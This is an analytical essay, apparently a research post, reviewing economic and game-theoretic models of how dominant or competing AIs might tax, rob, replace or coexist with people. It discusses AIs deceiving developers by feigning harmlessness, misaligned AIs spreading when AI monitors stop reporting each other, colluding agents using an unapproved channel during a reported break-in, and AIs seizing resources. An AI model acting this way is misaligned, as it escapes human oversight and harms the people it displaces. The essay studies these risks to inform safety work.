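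Even an impatient AI in the credit game leaves people alone at subsistence. Thompson ranks this outcome above any in which the AI steals from them, which he gives negative payoffs. The tax in the monopoly game also gives people a negative payoff. If zero means the same thing in both games, people would rather live at subsistence than pay the tax, which is odd, because the tax is supposed to leave them enough to make extra work worthwhile. If zero means different things, the payoffs can't be compared between games to tell which is better for people. Either way, the claim that people's welfare falls at each step doesn't follow.

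People do better in the credit game because Thompson lets them refuse to produce a surplus until the AI pays, whereas under the monopoly AI they can't refuse anything. It isn't obvious why a monopoly would take that choice away. People under a monopoly AI might bargain for a lower tax if they could also withhold their surplus, and if the monopoly AI could force people to work, an AI in the credit game might be able to do so too. The difference between the two results therefore depends more on what Thompson allows people to do than on how long the AI expects to deal with them.

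### Why a patient AI might replace people

Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if people can't punish the AI, they can't leave, and the AI is impatient. This omits the possibility that a patient AI stops needing people. Patience makes an AI more willing to protect people as a source of income, but also more willing to invest in a better source.

To see this, return to the AI that can collect a tax of 6 per period. Suppose it could spend 40 once on machines that would use the same land and energy and produce 10 per period from the next period onwards. The machines would add 4 to its income each period, so replacing people pays if

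4δ/(1 − δ) > 40, which means δ > 0.91.

An AI with a discount factor (a measure of its patience) below 0.5 robs people, and one with a discount factor above about 0.91 replaces them. People are safe only between these limits, where the AI keeps taxing them. If the machines cost 10 instead of 40, the upper limit falls to about 0.71. If they cost 2, it falls to 0.33, which is below the lower limit, so the AI won't keep taxing people however patient it is. Thompson's argument that a digital mind would be extremely patient is therefore a reason to worry, because a very patient AI would replace people.

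Lo and Zhao reach a similar result without assuming that AIs plan ahead. In their model, AI systems that share the same technology can break down together, and people help to restore them. Once investing in self-restoration becomes productive enough, natural selection can favour AI systems that do so over those that earn human help. Until then, the AI systems' dependence on people gives people some protection. If the human population shrinks, the AI systems lose help and weaken too, so under the model's assumptions they can't drive human numbers to zero.

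Replacing people may also be risky for the AI. Thompson describes an argument by the economist Joshua Gans that an AI intent on making paperclips might choose not to seize everything, because it would need to delegate work to other AIs and might be unable to control them. It would then have an alignment problem of its own. Thompson sets this aside by assuming that his AI is strong enough to control its helpers. If it isn't, people have an advantage as workers, since the AI already knows it can overpower them. But this advantage doesn't protect people from being replaced by machines too simple to threaten the AI, which might be enough for work such as mining zinc.

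### The land and energy that people use

People also take up space and use energy. Thompson relies on comparative advantage to explain why an AI would let people produce its zinc but, as with Smith's horses, comparative advantage doesn't guarantee them the land and energy they need to live.

Suppose the people in a region would produce 200 a year untaxed and 100 at a tax rate of 50%, of which the AI would collect 50. If the AI could make 40 by covering the region with solar panels and data centres, it would leave the people there. If it could make 52, it would remove them, even though they produce 100 on the same land, because it considers only the 50 it collects.

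Both sides could do better with a fixed rent. If the AI demanded 60 a year however much people produced, they would keep everything above that and have a reason to produce the full 200. They would keep 140, and the AI would get 60 instead of 52. But once people were producing 200, the AI could raise the rent. If people expected this, they would not work harder, and the AI would go back to comparing 50 with 52.

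Olson observes that most people lived under autocrats from soon after settled farming began until about the French Revolution, and that civilisation developed considerably in that time. These rulers had little reason to consider whether they would be better off without their subjects. They needed farmers to feed them and soldiers to fight for them, so emptying their land of people would have ruined them. This history is good evidence that rulers restrain themselves while they need their subjects, but much weaker evidence of how a ruler would behave if it could replace them all.

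Thompson briefly considers an AI that needs nothing from people but harms them by accident, for instance through pollution. He suggests that people could offer it something to stop, and that they would be willing to offer more the more harm it did. If people would lose 1,000 from the pollution and the AI would lose 10 by stopping, both could gain from a deal, but only if people own something worth at least 10 to an AI that, by assumption, doesn't need anything they have.

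### What people would keep

Even if the AI keeps people and taxes them for ever, they may be worse off than before it existed. In the earlier illustration, they produced 1 and kept all of it before the AI arrived. Under a single ruler that takes half, they keep a quarter of that amount. To leave them as well off as before, the AI would have to make them four times as productive, or sixteen times if three rulers taxed them independently.

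A dominant AI might achieve the fourfold increase. It gets half of any extra output, so it has a strong reason to give people better tools, and it could probably invent very good ones. But it would choose tools that raised its own revenue. If using the same resources elsewhere would raise that revenue more, it would have no reason to bring people back to the baseline.

People would keep more if the AI valued what they kept. In *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule*, McGuire and Olson (1996) prove a related result about democracies: a ruling majority that earns part of its income in the market takes less in tax for itself than an autocrat would, because it also loses market income when output falls. If its share of market income is large enough, it takes nothing for itself.

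In the earlier illustration, a ruling group that earned a third of all market income would set the tax at 25 per cent, and one that earned half would set it at zero. An AI would set the same rates if it valued each unit people keep at a third or a half as much as a unit of its own. At 25 per cent, people would keep about 0.56 instead of 0.25, so their productivity would only have to rise by a factor of about 1.8 to restore the baseline. Moderate care makes this much difference because taxing people reduces total output. Once the AI could produce more with people's resources than they could, taking those resources would no longer reduce output, and the AI would have to care about people much more to leave them as much.

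People might also keep some resources because the AI had all it wanted. Gans's paper, *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), uses a model called a jungle economy, in which stronger parties can take whatever they want from weaker ones without losing anything. If there are 100 units of resources and the AI at the top wants only 70, it leaves 30 for humans. But stronger people can also take from weaker ones, so the strongest person could take the remaining 30 and leave everyone else with nothing.

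A population in any of these positions could survive for a very long time, and some of its members might live comfortably. But this probably doesn't count as coexistence in the broad sense, because under Thompson's monopoly AI people have no say over the tax and cannot change who sets it. They also could not stop the AI from taking their land if it found a better use for it.

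## Do several rival AIs protect people better than one?

People under Thompson's monopoly AI had nowhere else to go. If several AIs held power, people might be able to leave a bad one for a better one. One of the AIs might care about them, or the AIs might be too wary of each other to attack anyone.

### Leaving an AI that steals

Thompson models people's option to leave as a repeated game. Several equally strong AIs each control an area and can take whatever they like from the people there, but nothing from their rivals. In every period, an AI can either steal all the local zinc or skim, taking little enough that people stay. If it steals, people permanently move part of their production to a rival's area.

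As in the monopoly game, S is what the AI gets from its first theft, T what it takes each period if it holds back, and s its income in each period after a theft. The condition for restraint is also the same as under monopoly:

δ ≥ (S − T)/(S − s).

With S = 10, T = 6 and s = 2, the AI again needs a discount factor (δ) of at least 0.5. The only difference is why a theft lowers its later income. Under a monopoly, people lose the incentive to produce, while with rival AIs they take their production elsewhere.

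So rivals make an AI more restrained only if they change these numbers, for example by lowering s. A monopoly AI that could still take 5 per period after a theft needed a discount factor of at least 0.8. If people could leave and the AI's later income fell to 1, a discount factor of about 0.44 would be enough.

Competition might also lower T, because an AI has to skim less to keep people who have a good alternative. People are better off while this lasts, but the AI then has less to lose by stealing. If T fell from 6 to 3 with s at 1, the AI would need a discount factor of about 0.78 to keep from stealing. Strong competition can therefore lead a very patient AI to skim less, but lead a less patient one to steal.

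Thompson says that people do better in this game than under a monopoly, but his payoffs support this only if the AI is impatient. People lose the same amount each period to a patient AI, whether it skims or taxes. An impatient AI robs them in both games, but people who can leave lose less afterwards because the rival takes less from them.

Thompson assumes that a milder rival exists, and suggests that it might want less zinc, be more benevolent or have a comparative advantage in stealing. If every rival would rob newcomers just as thoroughly, people would gain nothing by leaving, and no AI would have to worry about losing them.

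The rival doesn't have to be kind, though. A patient AI would tax newcomers instead of robbing them, for the same reason that a patient monopolist taxes its subjects. The option to leave, which economists call exit, can therefore protect people from an impatient AI if its neighbours are patient. It doesn't help if all the AIs are impatient, which is quite possible if their developers trained them in similar ways.

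For rivalry to protect people, the AIs also have to let them leave. Thompson doesn't give an AI the option of closing its borders, but one that can take anything from people could presumably stop them from leaving, as East Germany did when it built the Berlin Wall to keep its workers in. People also can't take zinc mines with them, so an AI that could mine with machines would lose very little when the miners left.

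### How much can competition win for people?

Thompson fixes the size of the skim, so his game doesn't show how far competing AIs would lower it. Suppose that people produce 100 a year wherever they live, and that any AI could make 40 a year by covering their land with data centres instead. An AI that took 60 from them could lose them to one that took 55, and so on down to 40. The bidding would stop there, because an AI that took less would earn more from data centres. People would keep 60. If data centres could earn 70, people would keep only 30, and if they could earn more than 100, every AI would do better to use the land for data centres than to let people live on it.

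Mohseni proves a limit of the same kind. Two or more AIs bid for people's cooperation, and people can work with only one of them. The winner gives people a share x of all resources and produces κ(1 − x), where κ is its capability. The losers produce κθ, where θ is the fraction of full productivity that an AI keeps without people. Each AI raises its bid until winning is worth no more than losing:

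κ(1 − x) = κθ, so x = 1 − θ.

Under a single AI, people could get at most 1 − θ, and they usually got less. In the earlier example with θ at 0.5, a single AI with equal bargaining power left them about 26 per cent of resources, while two competing AIs would give them 50 per cent. In Mohseni's simulation of an AI that becomes steadily more independent, competition would keep people above the pre-AI baseline until θ reached 0.67, compared with about 0.34 under a single AI.

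Competition would not keep people there beyond θ = 0.67. At θ = 0.8, people who need a quarter of all resources get only a fifth, whether two AIs are bidding or two thousand. Competition raises the price of what people supply only if AIs need it, and at θ = 1 no AI bids anything.

People can reach this limit only if they negotiate as one instead of undercutting each other, and only if the AIs bid separately. Copies of one model, or AIs run by one developer, may bargain as a single party, which would leave people dealing with effectively one AI.

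### Would the AIs compete or collude?

When several AIs tax the same population, collusion between them helps people because it lowers the combined rate. But if each AI has its own area, collusion hurts people by leaving them with no better area to move to.

Return to the AIs that could each make 40 from people's land, and suppose they all agree to take 90 from the people in their areas. Each then gains 50 a year over what it could make from the land. If one of them took slightly less, everyone would move there. With n AIs, all with equal populations, the cheat would gain almost 50n for one year. After that the others would compete again, and its gain would fall to zero. The agreement holds if

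50/(1 − δ) ≥ 50n, which simplifies to δ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

Two AIs need a discount factor of at least 0.5 to keep this agreement, ten need 0.9 and a hundred need 0.99, so more rivals make collusion harder. But the patience that Thompson relies on to prevent theft also helps AIs collude. If a hundred AIs were all very patient, none would rob people, but people would still keep only 10 of the 100 they produced instead of the 60 that competition would have left them.

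Collusion is easier if each AI has little room for newcomers. If each AI could take in only as many new people as it already had, cheating would bring it 100 at most, and the agreement would hold at a discount factor of 0.5 however many AIs there were. Collusion is harder if the other AIs take a long time to notice cheating.

Real AI agents have already cooperated in ways their developer did not intend. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, investigated the break-in at Hugging Face and reported in August 2026 that the agents behind it had exchanged messages and files on a board that nobody had approved. OpenAI had meant them to work in isolation.

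This shows that agents can set up their own channels and organise themselves without permission. It is much weaker evidence that rival AIs would collude. All of these agents belonged to OpenAI and were working on the same evaluation, so they had little to compete over, even if they ran on more than one model. AIs from different companies would each have something to gain by undercutting the others. Hundreds of the agents also stayed out of the attack, so cooperation was not automatic even among systems from one developer.

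### If one AI in ten is aligned

Exit and competition might protect people even if no AI cares about them. Having more AIs also raises the chance that at least one does. In a draft paper on how many superintelligent AIs to expect, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suppose that each new AI has a 10 per cent chance of being aligned with humanity. A world with one dominant AI then has a 10 per cent chance of going well, while in a world with a large population of AIs, about a tenth will be aligned. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively conclude that people are safer with many AIs, as long as a "critical mass" of aligned ones is enough to protect them.

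The answer depends heavily on how large that critical mass has to be. Suppose there are 20 AIs and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of being aligned. The chance that at least one is aligned is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for a single AI. But if people need five aligned AIs, the chance is only about 4 per cent, so they would be safer with a single AI.

The chances also depend on whether the AIs are independent. The next table compares 20 independent AIs with two cases in which AIs share their training. In one, four developers each run five AIs, and each developer's five are either all aligned or all misaligned. In the other, all 20 AIs are aligned or all 20 are misaligned.

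| Aligned AIs that people need | 20 independent AIs | 4 developers with 5 like AIs each | 20 like AIs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 34% | 10% |
| 3 | 32% | 34% | 10% |
| 5 | 4% | 34% | 10% |
| 6 | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| All 20 | Practically 0% | 0.01% | 10% |

If training makes all the AIs alike, having 20 of them is no safer than having one. If their training is only partly shared, the chance of getting at least one aligned AI is lower than with independent training, but the chance of getting five at once is higher, because the AIs tend to be aligned or misaligned together. Shared training therefore makes people less safe if one aligned AI is enough to protect them, but may make them safer if they need several.

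The critical mass matters even more in a larger population, because the aligned share is likely to be closer to a tenth. With 100 independent AIs, the chance that at least 5 per cent are aligned is about 98 per cent, while the chance that at least 20 per cent are aligned is about 0.2 per cent.

The bottom row of the table covers the case in which a single misaligned AI could kill everybody, perhaps with an engineered virus that no other AI could stop in time. People would then be safe only if every AI were aligned, so adding AIs would be much more dangerous for them even if alignment usually worked. If each AI independently had a 90 per cent chance of being aligned, there would be only about a 12 per cent chance that all of 20 AIs were aligned. Whether many AIs are safer than one therefore depends partly on whether aligned AIs could block an attack as easily as a misaligned one could launch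 it.

Developers could try to make the AIs more independent by building them differently. But as Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein point out, this may also make them harder to align, because a method that worked on one design might not work on another. Diversity could then lower the 10 per cent figure.

### What could a few aligned AIs do?

Whether aligned AIs can protect people depends on how much they control, not just on how many of them there are. If people need a quarter of all resources to reach the pre-AI baseline, aligned AIs that hold a tenth can't restore it even by giving everything away. If people need only 5 per cent, the same AIs could restore it by giving up half of what they have.

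If a tenth of the AIs are aligned, they may also hold less than a tenth of the power. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein mention the idea of an "alignment tax", where the constraints needed to align a system might make it slightly less capable than its rivals.

When several AIs care about people, each may rely on the others to give people resources. Each benefits when people do well, whichever AI gives the resources, so each would prefer that another AI did. Mohseni shows that in any equilibrium, an AI gives resources only if every AI that cares more about people has already given all it has.

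Suppose two AIs each have a capability of 10 and half of all resources, and the first puts a weight of 0.90 on human welfare while the second puts 0.88. Under his formulas, the first AI on its own would give people about 32 per cent of all resources, and the second on its own would give about 27 per cent. Together they still give about 32 per cent, all from the first. The second is useful to people only as a backup in case something happens to the first. These results assume that each AI's resources are fixed, although an AI that gives some away may grow more slowly than one that keeps everything.

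### Why two AIs might not gang up on people

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein give another argument for preferring many AIs, which applies even if most of them are misaligned. Small states often have some influence because larger ones want them as allies, and people might have influence among AIs for the same reason.

*Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, 2008) models alliances of this kind. In the model, any group with more than half of the total power can remove everyone else. Nobody can make a binding promise about what happens afterwards, so the winners may turn on each other.

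One of their examples has three members with powers of 3, 4 and 5. Suppose people have 3 and the other two members are AIs that don't care about them. Any two of the three have more than half of the total power of 12, so any pair could remove the third member.

| Who joins forces | Whom they remove | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| People (3) and the weaker AI (4) | The stronger AI | The weaker AI removes people |
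| People (3) and the stronger AI (5) | The weaker AI | The stronger AI removes people |
| The two AIs (4 and 5) | People | The stronger AI removes the weaker AI |

If any two of the three players (humans, a stronger AI and a weaker AI) joined forces to eliminate the third, the stronger partner would then eliminate the weaker one. The weaker partner can foresee this, so it refuses to join, and all three survive. The weaker AI also has a reason to defend people if the stronger AI attacks them, because without them it would face the stronger AI alone.

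Rivalry between two AIs can protect people who are much weaker than either, as long as people have more power than the gap between the AIs. With the AIs at 4 and 5, anything above 1 is enough. But if both AIs become ten times as powerful while people stay at 3, the gap grows to 10. The stronger AI then has 50 out of a total of 93, so it can remove everyone else without help. An AI that starts far enough ahead can do this immediately. For example, if people have 3 and the AIs have 4 and 8, the stronger AI needs no partner.

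People are in more danger if the two AIs are exactly equal. If each has a power of 4, they can remove people together, and afterwards neither has more than half of the remaining power. Each is then safe from the other, so nothing stops them from joining forces. Two copies of one model with the same amount of hardware would be nearly equal in power.

Adding another AI can also weaken people's position. Three AIs with powers of 4, 5 and 6 could remove people and then hold each other in check, just as the original three did, though they might not choose to. People and the two weaker AIs could also remove the strongest AI. In the economists' model they would, because the winners divide everything in proportion to their power, so each gets a larger share when its partners are weak. People's weakness would make them attractive allies. But an AI that wanted the land and energy that people use might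 prefer to keep a stronger partner that used less of both.

The model assumes that each side's power is a known number and that an attack by the stronger side always succeeds. If the AIs misjudged each other, the weaker one might join an attack on people, wrongly believing it was the stronger. A weaker AI that expected to grow quickly might also risk joining.

### What if AIs can keep promises to each other?

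People survive in this example because the weaker AI doesn't trust the stronger one. If the two AIs could bind themselves to share what they took, neither would have to fear the other, and they would have no reason to spare people. Suppose all three parties divide 12 units of resources in proportion to their power, so that the AIs get 4 and 5 and people get 3. If the AIs remove people and divide the 12 units by the same rule, they get about 5.3 and 6.7.

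*A high-level model of AI bargaining*, a 2026 essay, suggests that advanced AIs might be able to make credible commitments that humans cannot. Developers or AIs might build tools that let one AI inspect another's inner workings to check that it will keep its word. An AI might hand its decisions to a successor that it has trained to follow a certain policy. It might also make its behaviour depend on another AI's, for example by agreeing to share only if it can verify that the other will share too.

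These abilities are speculative, and the essay simplifies by considering only fully credible commitments. If AIs do acquire them, people could gain as well as lose. A rising AI that could bind itself to treat people well later would give them less reason to fight it or halt its development. But an AI may find it much easier to prove its intentions to another AI than to people, who might not understand the proof. People would then have no way to trust AIs that could trust each other.

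### An AI Leviathan

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, would rather have AIs cooperate on people's behalf than rely on distrust between AIs to keep people safe. He thinks competition tends to favour selfish AIs, and he considers several ways to counter this. One is an "AI Leviathan", a group of AIs that would together be strong enough to restrain any AI that became dangerous. The name comes from the philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who used it for a state powerful enough to stop its subjects from fighting each other.

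Another example from Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin shows how such a group could control a member much stronger than any of the others. If a third AI with a power of 10 joins the original three, it is stronger than any two of them together, but all three have 12 between them, more than half of the total of 22. None of them would side with the newcomer, because it would dominate any smaller group it belonged to. So the three remove it together and return to the balance of 3, 4 and 5, where no pair risks an attack.

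A Leviathan would also have to act quickly against an AI that was still weak, protect people even when its members had nothing to fear from each other, and stay together for as long as AIs existed. Its ability to act together against a dangerous AI would also let it act against people. It would be what Bostrom calls a singleton, because it could overrule everybody, even though it contained many AIs. People would depend on how it treated them, as they would under a single dominant AI.

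A Leviathan's members, however, could restrain one another. If most of them were aligned, they could stop the rest from turning the group against people. But if each of 20 AIs independently had a 10 per cent chance of being aligned, the chance of an aligned majority would be less than one in a million. Developers would have to become much better at alignment to build a Leviathan that was likely to be safe. Hendrycks also recommends designing AIs' goals carefully.

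A Leviathan of misaligned AIs might still protect people if its members accepted a general rule against attacking the weak. Each AI might support such a rule because it could one day be weak. But an AI that was confident of staying strong would have less reason to support it, and the members could instead agree on a rule that protected only AIs.

### Wars between AIs

Having many AIs could also expose people to wars between them. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein warn that humanity could become a "civilian casualty" of a long conflict that no side can win. They admit that if such conflicts were common enough, people might be safer gambling once on a single AI.

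The risk of war between rival AIs recurs every year, while people take the risk of a single AI only once, so rivals protect people better in the long run only if wars are very rare. If every war between AIs would kill everyone and nothing else would, a 2.3 per cent chance of war each year would give people about a 10 per cent chance of surviving for a century, the same as their chance with a single AI in the original argument. Over a thousand years, a risk of 0.23 per cent a year would give them the same chance.

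This comparison overstates the danger of having rival AIs, because many wars would leave survivors. It also assumes that a good single AI would stay safe for ever, although its successors might have different goals. But the number of possible wars grows quickly with the number of AIs. Twenty AIs form 190 pairs, so for the total risk to be 2.3 per cent a year, each pair's risk would have to be only about 0.012 per cent. However, an AI that has to defeat 19 rivals instead of one has less reason to attack.

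Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein doubt that two AIs would settle their disputes by bargaining, because they expect Fearon's causes of war to apply between AIs too. If the weaker AI made a concession to avoid war, the stronger one would still gain by attacking, and the concession would make the attack more likely to succeed.

Firm commitments might not prevent war either. In *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, two AIs can each commit to a demand before negotiating. If one commits to getting at least 50 per cent of a resource and the other to at least 70 per cent, no division satisfies both, and they may fight even though neither has lied or broken a promise. Each might also avoid learning about the other's commitments, so that the other has nothing to gain by committing first. If both do this, they could easily commit to incompatible demands.

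A commenter on the essay suggests that the clash might not be fatal. If two AIs each demanded 51 per cent, each could destroy a little of the other's share as punishment, and under the commenter's rule each would end up with 47 per cent. That loss would be small for the AIs, but it could be large for people if the 6 per cent destroyed included power stations they relied on.

AIs that don't care about people will generally count only their own losses when deciding whether to fight. Suppose two AIs dispute a prize worth 1, and each would lose 0.1 by fighting. One thinks it has a 70 per cent chance of winning, and the other thinks it has a 60 per cent chance. They therefore expect to gain 0.6 and 0.5 from a war. These add up to more than the prize, so no deal can satisfy both and they fight, even if the war would kill everyone on Earth.

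The result could change if even one of the AIs cared about people. If the second AI counted the harm to people as a further loss of 0.2, it would expect only 0.3 from war, and both AIs would prefer any division that gave it between 0.3 and 0.4 of the prize. But it would have to accept less than the 0.5 it would otherwise have demanded. If the other AI knew that its rival cared about people, it could demand the same concessions in every later dispute, and each one would leave the caring AI less able to protect anyone.

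## Do AIs that care about people survive competition with AIs that do not?

An AI that makes concessions to protect people ends up with fewer resources than its rivals. This can happen even if the AIs never come into conflict, because an AI can't use what it gives to people for its own growth. If AIs differ in how much they give, those that give least may gradually take over.

### How misaligned AIs spread

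Biologists use replicator dynamics to work out which variants in a population become common. A variant's share of the population rises if the variant grows faster than average and falls if it grows more slowly, whether or not anybody intends this. Mohseni applies the idea to AI by assuming that each variant grows in proportion to the resources it keeps.

Suppose aligned AIs leave people a share x_a of the resources they control, and misaligned AIs leave them nothing. Monitors catch a misaligned AI with probability q and remove a fraction σ of its resources, so it loses σq on average. For each unit of resources, an aligned AI keeps 1 − x_a and a misaligned one keeps 1 − σq. If z is the misaligned AIs' share of all AI resources, it changes at the rate

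z(1 − z)(x_a − σq),

so misaligned AIs spread whenever σq < x_a.

If x_a is 0.2 and nobody monitors, misaligned AIs that start with 1 per cent of the resources hold half after about 23 periods. (A period is the time in which an AI that kept everything would grow about 2.7-fold.) An average penalty of 0.1 only delays this to about 46 periods, while a penalty of 0.3 makes the misaligned AIs die out. More generous AIs are easier to displace, so if x_a were 0.4, even a penalty of 0.3 would be too small to prevent this.

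Mohseni counts any loss as a sanction, including the loss when a developer retires a system or customers leave it.

Care might also erode in small steps. Suppose one variant leaves people 0.15 instead of 0.2. It gains only 0.05, so a small average penalty would stop it, but monitors might barely notice the difference. Once that variant became normal, one that left people 0.1 would have the same advantage over it.

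### When the monitors are AIs

People may be unable to check huge numbers of fast AI systems themselves, and might leave the job to other AIs. If misaligned AIs don't report each other, the chance of detection falls as they spread. Mohseni writes this as q = q₀(1 − z), where q₀ is the chance of detection when almost every AI is aligned. Misaligned AIs neither gain nor lose ground when

σq₀(1 − z) = x_a, which gives z = 1 − x_a/(σq₀).

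With x_a = 0.2, σ = 0.8 and q₀ = 0.5, this tipping point is 1 − 0.2/0.4 = 0.5.

| Misaligned share (z) | Chance of detection | Average penalty | Misaligned AIs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45% | 0.36 | Shrink |
| 40% | 30% | 0.24 | Shrink |
| 50% | 25% | 0.20 | Hold steady |
| 60% | 20% | 0.16 | Spread |
| 90% | 5% | 0.04 | Spread |

If AIs became better at hiding and q₀ fell to 0.25, the tipping point would drop to zero, and misaligned AIs could spread from any starting share. A population could also pass the tipping point suddenly. If copies of one model held 60 per cent of AI resources and a faulty update made them all misaligned, the aligned AIs would lose their majority in a day.

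Mohseni recommends drawing monitors from outside the population they watch. If outsiders kept the chance of detection at 50 per cent, the average penalty would stay at 0.4, and misaligned AIs would die out even if they began with 90 per cent of the resources. But this assumes the outsiders could still take resources from AIs that held nearly all of them.

The model also assumes that monitoring uses no resources. If it did use them, aligned AIs that left monitoring to others would grow faster than those that did it, and monitoring might disappear. Monitors could live on the resources they confiscated, but they would find little to confiscate while misaligned AIs were rare.

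Mohseni also simulates selection while AIs become more capable, more independent and stronger in bargaining. Four fifths of the AI population starts with an alignment of at least 0.99, and 1 per cent doesn't care about people at all. If this mix never changes, average human welfare falls below the pre-AI baseline once capability has grown about 180-fold. This happens after about 110-fold growth with slow selection, 30-fold with medium selection and 7-fold with fast selection. Mohseni chose the speeds, so these figures show only that faster selection pushes welfare below the baseline after less growth.

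### Why one well-aligned AI is not enough

Human welfare is a public good for AIs that care about people. They all benefit from it, whoever provides it, so they tend to leave the giving to one another. Mohseni proves that this good is harder to sustain when AIs grow in proportion to what they keep. If even one AI that holds resources cares too little about people, the share left to people falls in a finite time to x_h or below, where x_h is the share that just restores their pre-AI welfare. An AI cares too little if it is no more aligned than a single AI with all the bargaining power would need to be.

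Suppose that people need 25 per cent of all output. An aligned AI holds 80 per cent of AI resources and gives people 30 per cent of all output, while a misaligned AI holds the other 20 per cent and gives nothing. Out of every 100 units produced, the aligned AI keeps 50 and the misaligned one keeps 20, so the misaligned AI grows 1.6 times as fast relative to its size. Once the AIs' combined resources have grown about 22-fold, the aligned AI holds only a quarter of them. From then on, people get less than the 25 per cent they need, even though the aligned AI gives them everything it produces.

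Mohseni says this result goes against a suggestion by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne that a single well-aligned AI could be enough. The result also gives people a reason to prefer fewer AIs, since any extra one might be badly aligned and outgrow the rest.

However, the theorem assumes that there are no sanctions and that AIs consider only the current period. A patient AI that cared about people could give them just enough to live on, grow almost as fast as its rival and be generous later. If the aligned AI in the example gave people 2 per cent of output instead of 30, it would still hold about 77 per cent of AI resources after those resources had grown a thousandfold. But until it became generous, monitors could not tell it from an AI that never intended to be generous, so they would not know which to punish.

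### Natural selection or breeding?

Hendrycks argues that real AI development will favour AIs that put themselves first. Natural selection requires only three conditions, which the biologist Richard Lewontin set out. Individuals must vary, later versions must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread faster than others. AI meets all three, because companies build different systems, base new ones on old ones and copy whatever succeeds.

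Hendrycks uses "selfishness" to mean behaviour that helps an AI spread at others' expense, whatever its intentions. Suppose one company tells its AI never to break the law, and another tells its AI not to get caught breaking it. The second AI has more options, so it will generally do better and other companies will copy it. Hendrycks also expects competition to make companies give AIs more authority and check them less. Even if some developers built altruistic AIs, he thinks less altruistic ones would outcompete them.

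The philosophers Boudry and Friederich reply in *The Selfish Machine?* that the result of selection depends on who does the selecting. Dogs also meet Lewontin's conditions, but many breeds are meek and obedient because people killed aggressive dogs or stopped them from breeding. AI developers similarly decide which systems to release, copy or withdraw. GPT-4, for example, did not produce GPT-5 by copying itself in the wild. This control may weaken if AIs do more of the designing and testing of their successors.

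Breeding can be treated as a severe sanction in Mohseni's model. A developer that withdraws a misaligned system removes all its resources, so the sanction's severity, σ, is 1. If x_a is 0.2, developers need to catch just over a fifth of misaligned systems in each period. The disagreement with Hendrycks is therefore partly about how often developers would notice a problem and partly about whether they would want to fix it.

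Breeders select for what they want, which may be bad for everyone else. Boudry and Friederich stress that a "domesticated" AI need not be safe, since people have bred dogs to fight and an army might select the AIs that are best at killing. A company might also keep an AI that broke pollution rules. If the AI earned the company an extra $10 million a year and regulators caught it one year in ten, the fine would have to exceed $100 million to make a law-abiding AI more profitable.

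Boudry and Friederich argue that even ruthless market competition need not produce selfish AIs, and compare AI with aviation and nuclear energy. But the harm an AI does might be hidden or fall on people who never chose to use it, whereas a plane crash is easy to see and drives away the airline's customers.

An AI that understood how developers were selecting might also pretend to be harmless. Boudry and Friederich agree that a selfish AI would do this, but point out that the objection assumes the AI is already selfish. For natural selection to make AIs selfish, they would have to become gradually more selfish over many generations without developers responding effectively, and Boudry and Friederich know of no compelling reason to expect this. This is a good reply to the claim that selection creates selfishness, but a weaker one to Mohseni's result, which requires only that a misaligned variant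 appears somehow, perhaps through a training mistake, and is hard to catch.

Both sides agree that AIs competing and reproducing without human supervision would be very dangerous. Boudry and Friederich call this "going feral", like domestic animals that escape and breed freely. In a later Quillette essay, *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Boudry calls Darwinian selection "a proven mechanism for producing selfish and aggressive creatures", and says it works just as well in computers. Boudry and Friederich add that intelligent AIs might plan their own evolution instead of leaving it to blind selection. This would benefit people only if the AIs took human interests into account when planning.

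### How much governance is enough?

*A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence* (Chakraborty, 2026) simulates what happens under moderate, absent or excessive governance. The simulation tracks how well humans are doing, how developed AI is, how strong and legitimate governance is, and how much conflict there is. In the model, humans and AI help each other grow, while governance restrains conflict.

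| Governance | Coexistence index | AI domination index | Conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 0.991 | 0.000 | 0.060 |
| None | 0.320 | 0.452 | 0.374 |
| Too much | 0.352 | 0.000 | 0.207 |

The coexistence index is high when human welfare, AI development and governance are all high and conflict is low. Chakraborty describes the index in words but gives no formula. Strict rules can lower the index even if people are no worse off, because AI development counts towards it.

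Suppose the index were the average of the first three quantities minus conflict. With humans at 0.8, AI at 0.1, governance at 0.9 and conflict at 0.2, the score would be 0.4. Leaving AI development out of the average would raise it to 0.65. AI did not dominate people at all in Chakraborty's over-governed case, so anyone worried mainly about domination might prefer that world to a riskier one with a higher score.

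The results also depend heavily on the form of the equations. With only one quantity, x, Chakraborty's general model would be

dx/dt = b − ax − νx³,

where b is outside support, a is the strength of restraint minus the strength of mutual help, and ν limits runaway growth. Governance increases a. If x is small enough to ignore the last term, it settles at b/a, so doubling a halves the level at which x settles. If a falls below zero, x may have more than one place to settle, some much worse than others. Too much governance therefore holds things back and too little makes them unstable largely because the model defines governance as a brake.

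Chakraborty proves that the full system always settles at the same point if restraint is stronger than mutual help. But Chakraborty calls any point where the system stops changing a "coexistence equilibrium", even if people are doing badly there. The model also has no players with competing interests. It assumes that society as a whole moves towards a higher value of a formula for coexistence, and a game-theoretic model would need to explain much of this rather than assume it.

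Chakraborty also varied the starting levels of AI development and governance. About 52.5 per cent of the starting points led to coexistence, 40.5 per cent to AI domination and 7 per cent to a state with little benefit. The outcome depended mainly on how developed AI was at the start, and low or moderate levels usually led to coexistence. If these runs differed only in their starting points, they cannot satisfy the theorem's condition, which allows only one final state. The percentages are shares of the starting points, not probabilities, and Chakraborty describes the experiments as tests of the model's consistency, not measurements of real societies.

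### When rivalry helps people and when it harms them

Competition between AIs lets people leave an AI that treats them badly, and losing them penalises that AI. But competition also rewards AIs that keep more for themselves. Which effect is stronger depends on θ, the fraction of full productivity that an AI retains without human help.

Suppose that everyone leaves any AI that gives people nothing. An AI they have left grows in proportion to θ, while one that gives them x_a and keeps their help grows in proportion to 1 − x_a. The generous AI grows faster if

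x_a < 1 − θ.

This is also the most that an AI that does not care about people would give in return for their help. When x_a is 0.2, exit makes selfish AIs rarer as long as θ is below 0.8, but above that they spread even though everyone has left them.
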